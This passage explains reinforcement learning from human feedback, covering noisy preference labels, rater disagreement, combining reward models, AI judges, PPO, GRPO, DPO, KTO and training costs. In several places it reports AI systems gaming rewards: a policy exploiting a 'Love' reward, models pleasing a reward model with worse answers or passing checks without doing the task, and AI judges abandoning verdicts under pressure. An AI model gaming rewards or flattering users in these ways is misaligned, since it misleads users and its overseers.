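Similarly, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of a model's training labels with random ones, and the model's accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%. But real raters err most on pairs that are hard to tell apart, and Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest.

It is hard to tell how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software that flagged 3.6% of labels as suspicious in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's data and 48% in SHP, another public collection. The last figure is close to the share that would be wrong if labels were assigned at random. But a flagged label may reflect a reasonable minority opinion, and the software would flag few labels in a dataset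 where they all share one bias.

Some choices may not be firm enough to be right or wrong. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants did not notice in 91% of 200 such cases. They saw only one answer when explaining their choice and had no personal stake in the text, so the result may reflect inattention as much as weak preferences.

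### Meta's three-rater experiment

Paying for several judgements per pair is the obvious remedy for noise. To see what this buys, Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair from a sample of user conversations. They built three training sets: one with only the pairs on which all three agreed, one with every judgement including the contradictory ones, and one with a single judgement per pair, drawn at random. They then tested each model on single random judgements and on unanimous pairs. These are the results for the ordinary reward model, which scores one answer at a time:

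| Training data | Accuracy on single judgements | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new data | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The training seems to have achieved almost nothing when the models are tested on single labels, but the same models gained about four points on unanimous pairs. Training on single judgements worked as well as training on unanimous pairs, which took three times as many judgements to find. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore use single judgements for training and the extra judgements for the test set.

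Unanimous pairs are also easier, because they exclude cases where the answers are equally good or where people want different things. Accuracy on them measures whether the model has learned what everybody agrees on. Nie and colleagues add that their task was to judge how engaging a reply was, and that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement in training as well.

### When people want different things

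Adding more raters reduces errors but can't remove real differences in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. Wu cites research that found disagreement with systematic causes in more than 30% of examples.

The Bradley-Terry loss treats such disagreement like noise. Suppose 60% of parents want a short explanation of the moon landing and 40% want a detailed one. The best-fitting model puts the short answer ahead by 0.4, the same difference it would learn if every parent leaned slightly towards the short one. Training on that reward makes short answers more common for everyone, including the 40% who want detail. Raters from a group in which 60% wanted detail would have moved the policy the other way. Counting preferences also leaves out how much the choice matters to each parent, so the short answer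 gets the higher reward even if the majority barely care and the minority can't use it at all.

With three groups, averaging can hide all of their preferences. Suppose one third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score, although every comparison had a clear winner.

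The reward model can adapt to different people only if its input includes information about who is asking. Most parents would agree on how long an answer should be if the prompt says "Explain it to a six-year-old", and a summary of the user's earlier preferences can also indicate the right length. Without such information, the developer has to choose a default, or the default will depend on the mix of raters.

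### Combining several rewards

Different qualities pose a similar problem, because a helpful answer may be unsafe and a popular one may be wrong. Developers often train a separate reward model for each quality and add up the scores:

$$R(x, y) = w_1 r_1(x, y) + w_2 r_2(x, y) + \dots$$

In an invented example, answer A is an accurate account of the moon landing. Answer B leaves out how the astronauts got home but ends with warm praise for the child. The weight on helpfulness stays at 1, and only the weight on users' predicted liking changes.

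| | Helpfulness | Liking | Total with liking at 0.2 | Total with liking at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.94** | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.86 | **1.10** |

The winner changes when the weight passes one third. The raters' judgements are the same, but the policy would now learn to praise children and not mention that the astronauts came home from the Moon.

The weights are also hard to interpret, because their effect depends on the scale of each score. If a quarter of one reward model's labels are reversed, it learns score differences of at most about 1.1, as shown above. A model with 5% of its labels reversed can learn differences of up to 2.9. With equal weights, the second model would have almost three times as much influence on clear cases. Developers can rescale the scores to a similar spread before adding them, but they still have to decide how much liking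 should count relative to helpfulness.

Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own prompts. The safety model scored answers to prompts that tried to provoke harmful replies, the helpfulness model scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems, and the Love model scored answers to prompts from ordinary use. Weights then set how strongly each task influenced the policy. The researchers found it important to use each reward model on the kind of prompt it was suited to. Separating the prompts was also their main protection against a flaw in the Love model, which gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom like being refused. Filtering the training data had barely reduced this flaw. The disadvantage of the separation is that no other reward model checks the Love model's scores on everyday prompts.

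The developer could instead set a hard constraint, such as a helpfulness score of at least 0.8, and choose the best-liked answer among those that pass. Being well liked could then no longer make up for a low helpfulness score, and Answer B would lose at any weight. Han and colleagues suggest such a constraint for future work, after their simple mixture let the policy exploit the Love reward. But scores from a Bradley-Terry model aren't reliably comparable across prompts, so the same threshold could be strict for one prompt and lax for another. The developer could avoid this by requiring each answer to score at least as high as the current model's answer to the same prompt.

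### AI judges in place of raters

All these methods work the same way if the judgements come from another language model. Lambert reports that teams without the money or contacts to hire raters often use such judgements, or a reward model that somebody else has published. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of the preference data for their latest models comes from people.

Larger developers tend to divide the work between human raters and AI judges. At Meta, raters' comparisons train the main reward model, while AI judges check thousands of answers for narrower problems, such as breaking the user's instructions or refusing a harmless request. People could do these checks too, but not for every candidate version.

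On some tasks, a general model now judges about as well as a specialised one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to rate the same answers as their six reward models. The 30% of answers that the two Claude models rated highest had average human ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, in the lower half of the reward models' range of 3.20 to 3.33.

AI judges also have weaknesses, and one is that they can change their verdicts under pressure. Wu tested fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, by asking them to choose between two answers and then pressing them to switch. Among the thirteen models with a clean test, the typical one switched 91% of the time. Newer models may switch less often, and a developer can avoid the problem by ending the conversation after the first verdict. As with rubric graders, adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share.

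Developers therefore still check automatic labels against human ones. Before launching its character model publicly, Meta had people compare each new version with the previous one. Its reward model predicted that the new versions would win 54% to 58% of comparisons, but people preferred them in only 50% to 53%. Sometimes people check the labels by reading the data. UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model, contained a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. According to Wu, people discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

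## Updating the model from the reward

A reward model can score any answer, and training uses those scores to update the policy's weights. It has to do this cautiously because some of the scores are wrong. If training made the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as likely as possible, the policy would end up giving that answer every time, even when the reward model had overrated it.

### The objective and its optimum

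The standard objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's answer probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the policy from just before reinforcement learning. For each prompt $x$, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

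The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that divergence. Lambert derives the policy that maximises the objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

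Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the moon prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives a dry one with probability 0.8 and a clear one with probability 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, so the probability of the clear answer rises to 0.54 / 1.34, or about 0.40. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 0.65, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy almost never gives the dry answer.

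At $\beta = 1$, keeping the reference model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.2 and no penalty for moving away from it. Always giving the clear answer gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.6. The mixture of the two answers with the highest reward minus penalty has an average reward of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.11.

Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves this optimum unchanged, because the constant also appears in $Z(x)$ and cancels. The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores therefore don't affect it. The scale of the rewards does, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The optimum also depends heavily on the reference model. If that model gives an excellent answer once in a million tries, a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ raises that to about seven in a million, provided all other answers have a reward of 0.

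Developers also have to choose how long to keep the same reference. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, warn against replacing it with the latest policy after every round of training, because the effect of the same reward then compounds with each round. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the probability of the clear answer would rise from 0.40 to 0.65 in the second round and 0.83 in the third, and eventually the policy would give only that answer. As a compromise, Meta uses a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints as the reference for its character model, according to Nie and colleagues.

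Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers train more on problems with checkable answers, and that many developers drop them entirely for reasoning models. This is weak evidence that training on human preferences can work without KL penalties, because a program that checks a maths answer is harder to exploit than a reward model.

### The policy gradient

Nobody can calculate the optimum directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ adds up every text the model could possibly write. Training instead samples some answers and adjusts the weights a little at a time. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward, including any penalty, the direction of the adjustment is the policy gradient:

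$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer was than expected. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the further $A$ is from zero, the larger the update.

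The logarithm makes the calculation possible. The exact gradient is a sum over all answers of each answer's reward times the change in its probability. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, this sum equals the average of the reward times $\nabla \log \pi$ over answers the policy generates, which can be estimated from a few samples. The reward can come from any source, including a human click, because the formula uses only its value.

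To include the KL penalty in this calculation, the program can subtract $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each sampled answer's reward. In the moon example with $\beta = 1$, both answers have a net reward of about 0.30 once the clear answer's probability reaches 0.40. Because the net rewards are equal, the weights then stop changing on average.

Training could use the raw reward in place of the advantage, but the estimates of how to update the model would be very noisy. Two answers with scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would both be made much more likely, and the better one would gain more than the other only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, such as their average of 100.8, gives advantages of +0.4 and −0.4. Lambert shows that a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen answer reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

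### PPO and GRPO

The policy gradient formula holds only for answers from the policy that is being updated. Generating answers is slow, however, so developers commonly take one to four steps on each batch, and from the second step on, the batch comes from a slightly older policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, was designed for this situation. It compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the answer was sampled, and maximises

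$$\min\left(\rho A, \; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon) \, A\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}.$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.50. If its advantage is positive, training pushes the probability up until it passes 0.60, then stops pushing. If the advantage is negative, training pushes the probability down until it falls below 0.40, then stops. If an earlier step moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula keeps the full push in place to correct it.

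Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy, while the KL penalty limits the total change across batches. Ten batches that each raised a token's probability by a fifth would take it from 0.10 to 0.62.

Clipping can also limit useful changes. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.012, even if it starts the step that solves the problem. Lambert describes two newer algorithms that address this. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer, and CISPO limits the ratio but lets every token keep contributing.

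To get an advantage for each token, PPO trains a value function, usually another copy of the language model, that predicts the final reward from each point in the answer. This takes a lot of memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without it by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

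Suppose four explanations of the moon landing score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the best explanation more likely and the worst less likely, and the two average ones contribute nothing to the update. All tokens in an explanation share its advantage, so a wrong date in the best one becomes more likely along with the rest of it.

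Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between scores. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 would produce the same advantages, although the difference of 0.02 between the best and worst answers may be only noise in the reward model. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Lambert points out that this omission also weakens the signal from hard problems that only one answer in the group gets right, and these may be the most valuable problems.

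Nie and colleagues at Meta first used a method based on pairs of newly generated answers. They later switched to GRPO because users engaged more with it in A/B tests, which randomly assign each user one of two versions. They add that several other design choices can matter more than the exact algorithm.

### Cursor Tab, where users supply the reward

This also works without a reward model if users react to enough answers. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes such a case. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers quickly accept or reject nearly every suggestion they see.

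Too many bad suggestions distract programmers. One solution is a separate filter that hides suggestions with a low chance of acceptance, and GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, had one in 2022. Cursor's developers wanted the model itself to learn when to stay quiet. In the simplified version they describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

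$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, and training makes the model more likely to show nothing. The rewards for acceptance and rejection thus set a threshold of 25%, without the model having to output a probability. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

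The policy gradient requires reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Users therefore see both the good and bad suggestions that the model tries during training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain is mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and then rewrite it.

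A chatbot can't easily copy this approach because few users rate its answers, and a missing rating doesn't show whether the user liked the answer. Ignoring a Tab suggestion, by contrast, counts as a rejection. A reward model can also score several answers to the same prompt, while a Tab user reacts only to the one suggestion on the screen.

### Training on scores, pairs, verdicts and corrections

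Other methods avoid the policy gradient, and the choice among them depends largely on what feedback the developer has.

| Method | Feedback it needs | Answers it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO | A score for every new answer | The current policy's answers |
| Rejection sampling | Any score that can rank answers | The best of several samples |
| DPO | Pairs with a preferred answer | Both answers in each pair, usually collected in advance |
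| KTO | Single verdicts, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Rated answers, usually collected in advance |
| SFT on corrections | A rewritten answer | The rewritten text |

The simplest way to use a score is rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the best of several answers. The score can come from a reward model, a rubric or a software test. If the policy gives the clear moon explanation 20% of the time, a set of four samples has a 59% chance of containing at least one clear explanation, so fine-tuning on the best of four moves the policy towards giving it 59% of the time. The discarded answers aren't used in training, so training doesn't directly make the model less likely to give them. Meta rebuilds its rejection-sampling data for every new model version. Some of the candidate answers come from models with 405 billion weights, so the 70-billion-weight model that Meta deploys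 can learn from a larger one.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the optimum given above and solves it for the reward. Let $h(y)$ stand for $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the log-ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference. With $h^*$ for the optimal policy, the reward is

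$$r(x, y) = \beta\left[h^*(y) + \log Z(x)\right].$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$, which nobody can calculate, cancels. What remains is a loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ that depends only on $h_\theta$, the log-ratio for the policy in training:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)\right]\right).$$

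Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and it requires no sampling. However, the loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3, with $\beta = 1$. Doubling the chosen answer to 0.4 without changing the rejected one gives a loss of 0.41. Cutting the chosen answer to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.03 gives a loss of only 0.18, although the policy now gives the preferred answer half as often as the reference does. The probability taken from both has gone to answers that nobody has compared. Lambert reports that both probabilities often do fall in practice, and that the exact effect on quality is unclear. Meta uses DPO on a small set of pairs to fix urgent safety and style problems quickly, and uses reinforcement learning for most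 of the work on engagement.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses, can learn from single verdicts, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. KTO takes the same log-ratio of policy to reference as DPO and compares it with an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference on average. A thumbs-up pushes the answer's ratio above that level, a thumbs-down pushes it below, and the push weakens once the ratio is far from that level. The developer can weight the two verdicts differently, which helps when one is much more common. However, KTO does not correct biases in the verdicts, such as users' habit of giving a thumbs-up to a friendly goodbye.

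Corrections are useful when every answer is bad. Meta's raters sometimes find that both replies contradict the character's description. Comparing them would only reward the less faulty reply, so the raters write a better one. Supervised fine-tuning on the new reply teaches the policy what to write but does not directly discourage the original mistake. A developer who wants both effects can use the two replies as a DPO pair, with the correction preferred, much as Jin and colleagues did with rewrites based on users' complaints.

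### What fixed pairs leave out

Ordinary DPO uses pairs collected before training, which become less relevant as the model changes. Suppose DPO teaches a model to explain the moon landing in simpler words, but the model also starts ending every explanation with a quiz. If none of the old pairs contains a quiz, the loss doesn't directly reflect this habit. A method that samples new answers during training would produce answers with quizzes, and a reward model could give them lower scores.

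*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, used the same loss function to compare offline training on fixed pairs of answers with online training on fresh answers, ranked by a model trained on those pairs. On four public datasets, the online policies generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the starting model, even though the offline policies had the advantage of a search over many training settings and the online ones used a single fixed choice. It was not obvious that fresh answers would help much, because the ranking model had learned from the same pairs used in offline training.

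Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Data variety, the quality of the answers in the data and model size each failed to explain it. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which of two answers people preferred, but they wrote worse answers. This suggests that a model can learn to recognise good answers without becoming more likely to write them. The most reliable remedy was to build the fixed dataset from answers close to those of the starting policy. The study used older models, and another model judged the results.

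Kim and colleagues propose a reason why fresh answers help. If the starting policy rarely writes good answers, most comparisons in the first batch are between mediocre ones. One round of training makes good answers somewhat more common, so the next batch contains more of them and reveals finer differences. They prove that, in a simplified setting with reliable feedback and large enough batches, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A method that uses only the starting policy's answers improves far more slowly.

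Their experiment with Llama 3 8B shows a more modest difference. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and corrects the score for answer length. The win rate was 32.0% before this training, 41.3% after three passes over fixed data, and 45.4% after three rounds with fresh answers. One round with fresh answers gave only 39.8%, so the benefit came from repeating the process.

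A policy doesn't need new answers after every training step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the program that generates answers received the latest weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and on WildChat requests, where a reward model scored the answers.

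| Training | Maths (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, answers from the starting model only | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, new weights every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the benefit remained when the answers were up to ten steps old. A delay of 100 steps did no harm for maths but made training unstable for chat. DPO with fresh answers did at least as well as GRPO, so the age of the answers mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The chat test corrects for length, but its figures probably still overstate the gain in quality somewhat, because the reward model favoured long answers and answers grew longer during online training.

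Training on fresh answers did not preserve skills that the reward did not measure. The model trained online only on chat prompts fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on the maths test. Training on chat and maths prompts in the same run raised the score to 57.3%.

Some models improve more at first from existing answers than from their own. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on existing pairs of answers from UltraFeedback or on pairs of the model's own answers. One model chose the winners for both kinds of pairs. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from the existing ones. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 from its own answers and 12.7 from the existing ones. After Zephyr had trained on the existing pairs, a second round added 12.5 points with its own answers and only 3.0 with the existing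 ones. Phi-2, the smallest model, got slightly worse when it started with its own answers.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits from high-quality answers close to its own. A model that writes only poor answers learns little from comparing them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit, in that sampling new answers from a model can do little for good behaviour it hardly ever produces. In that case, written answers or corrections are a better start.

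Some developers successfully use pairs in which neither answer comes from the model they are training. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025. For both, the chosen answers came from a version of Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The theory is that a clear difference in quality matters more than where the answers come from. Lambert thinks DPO ends up slightly behind reinforcement learning but remains a sensible choice, because it is simple and the data usually matter more than the algorithm.

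In these experiments, automatic judges gave feedback on fresh answers at almost no cost. The results therefore show what a developer loses by training on old answers, but not what happens when the reward model becomes outdated. To update the reward model, people have to judge the new policy's answers, which takes days or weeks instead of seconds.

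## How training on feedback differs from pretraining

Pretraining text stays the same however good the model is, so a developer can prepare trillions of tokens in advance. The table compares pretraining with RLHF and with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems.

| | Pretraining | RLHF | Reinforcement learning on checked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a better score | A high probability for the actual next token | An answer that people are likely to prefer | An answer that passes the check |
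| Who writes the text | Mostly people, in advance | Mostly the model itself | The model itself |
| How often a signal arrives | At every token | Once per answer | Usually once per attempt |
| Who decides what is good | Whoever wrote and selected the text | Raters, experts or users, and whoever instructs them | Whoever wrote the answer key or test |
| Do the data change with the model? | No | The answers do; the human labels change only when people judge again | Yes |
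| Typical failure | Repeating errors found in the text | Pleasing the reward model with a worse answer | Passing the check without doing the task |

People who write web pages rarely know that a language model will be trained to predict their text, but developers choose which pages to use. DeepSeek, for example, writes in the model card for its V4 models that it filters public text from the internet and adds licensed data.

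### One kind of update on different texts

For all these differences, the updates themselves look much alike. Both kinds of training move the weights in directions that make a text $y$ more or less likely after a prompt $x$:

$$\text{pretraining:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

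Pretraining makes all the text in a collection more likely. Reinforcement learning uses text the model generates and multiplies each update by the advantage $A$, which makes the text less likely when $A$ is negative.

In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat some reinforcement learning as ordinary prediction of the model's own successes. Their program samples several answers to a problem and weights each correct one by 1 divided by the share that were correct. If two of eight answers are right, each gets a weight of 4 and the other six get 0. The model then trains on the weighted answers with the same loss as in pretraining. On this view, the developer mainly decides which texts to include, in what proportions and when. The simplest version needs answers marked right or wrong, but Song and colleagues extend it to graded rewards.

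If a model tends to give 1959 as the year of the moon landing, pretraining can correct this only indirectly, by including pages with the right date in the training data, while reinforcement learning can give the model's own wrong answer a low score.

The two objectives also treat conflicting texts differently. Suppose 30% of the pages on a question repeat a myth and 70% give the facts. The next-token loss is lowest when the model matches these proportions and repeats the myth 30% of the time. If reinforcement learning then gives the facts a reward of 1 and the myth 0, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy repeats the myth only 5.5% of the time, or never if there is no penalty.

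Reinforcement learning can't easily train a language model from scratch, however. AlphaZero, a program for chess and other board games, learned from self-play alone and became stronger than programs that had first imitated people. But a language model with random weights would have to find a good answer by chance. If it chose among 100,000 tokens at random, it would write a particular ten-token sentence on average once in $10^{50}$ attempts, and until it wrote something acceptable, every answer would earn the same low reward.

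### How much information a judgement carries

A comparison of two answers has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. Rater mistakes reduce this amount. If a rater picks the better answer 83% of the time, a rate that roughly fitted OpenAI's data on summaries, each choice provides only about a third of a bit about which answer is better.

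Reactions from users carry less, because most messages get none. If a reaction occurs with probability $p$, the average information per message is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Users gave the heart emoji to about 0.1% of messages in the Meta chatbot that Han and colleagues studied. A heart this rare carries about 10 bits of information, while each message without one carries only 0.0014 bits. The average is 0.011 bits, so it takes almost 90 messages to collect one bit. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, which increases the average to 0.47 bits per example, mostly by leaving out messages without hearts.

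In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 carries one bit of information, and a token at 0.01 carries 6.6 bits. Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on six trillion tokens, or 1.5 terabytes of information if we assume an average of two bits per token. InstructGPT's reward model learned from raters' rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts. Even if raters had ranked nine answers to every prompt without ties, each ranking would contain at most 18.5 bits, for a total of at most 77 kilobytes.

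The comparison exaggerates the difference in useful information, since much of what surprises a model in web text is trivia such as phone numbers. It also applies only to the human labels, and a reward model usually starts with the knowledge of a pretrained language model. Meta's model for predicting hearts started from a version of Llama 3 8B that could already follow instructions, so it presumably didn't have to learn from the hearts what a warm or a rude reply looks like, only which of these differences mattered. If a model already recognised a thousand qualities that might explain people's choices, and one of them did, ten comparisons could in principle identify it, provided each ruled out half of those remaining.

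The reward model can then score as many new answers as the developer can generate. Han and colleagues trained their policy for about 10,000 steps, with 128 examples per step and four candidate answers per example. This produced roughly five million answers, which the reward model scored without any new clicks.

These scores add no new information about what people want, because they all depend on the same labels and pretraining. Only new judgements can provide that.

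An automatic check that only marks answers right or wrong also gives at most one bit of information per answer, and a reasoning model's answer may be very long. But a program can check any number of attempts without more human labels, so the main limit is how much computation the developer can buy.

### The cost of each phase

OpenAI measured the compute used to train GPT-3 and InstructGPT in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining figure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) still listed only 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, compared with 2,664,000 for pretraining. The post-training figure probably leaves out the compute used for the R1 models, from which DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason.

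Pretraining made up 90–99% of training computation when officials drafted the EU's AI Act, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computation. The share has fallen since. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the best public breakdown, counting the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3's final training runs and for all the experiments and failed runs before them.

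| Phase | Final run of the 32B reasoning model | Whole model family, with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 4,074,452 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 661 | 67,269 |
| Reinforcement learning on checked tasks | 95,900 | 1,412,630 |

In Olmo 3's final run, reinforcement learning took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and preference training took 0.06% as many, or 661 hours. The preference training didn't use human judgement, since the preferred answers came from a stronger language model and the rejected answers from a weaker one. With all experiments included, reinforcement learning took 17% of the Olmo 3 family's GPU-hours.

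Most of that time goes into generating answers. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it, so the chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time. Pretraining doesn't have this wait because its text already exists.

Reinforcement learning therefore looks larger when measured in GPU-hours than in operations. In a separate analysis of development costs, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5–20%. If the figures for Olmo 3 were 30% and 10%, reinforcement learning would have needed about 3% as many operations as pretraining, compared with 9% as many GPU-hours.

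Other developers devote more resources to post-training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for the larger version of this model, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, cost \$2.6 million. Generating answers took 43.8% of the money, updating the model 43.5%, and grading 12.7%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training this coding model took more computation than pretraining its base model. It gives no absolute figures, so a small base model may explain part of this.

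Published compute figures for reinforcement learning on people's reactions are much smaller. One run by Han and colleagues trained a Meta model on 256 GPUs for one or two days, which is 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours. That is at most about an eighth of what Olmo 3's reasoning model needed, although Meta's model had more than twice as many weights.

The best way to split computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning is still uncertain. In chess experiments reported in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best share for reinforcement learning kept growing as total computation increased. By their fitted formula, it is about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which studies a much simpler mathematical system, finds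 that the best share first rises and then falls. In both papers, pretraining gets most of the computation, and neither used human judgements as the reward.

### Whether feedback can teach anything new

Many researchers think post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. Lambert calls this the elicitation view and compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, which a team keeps all season while improving nearly everything around it. In his example, the average benchmark score of OLMoE, a small model, rose from 35 to 48 after its developers changed the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. The gain shows how much post-training can add to one base model, but not whether the base model already had the abilities.

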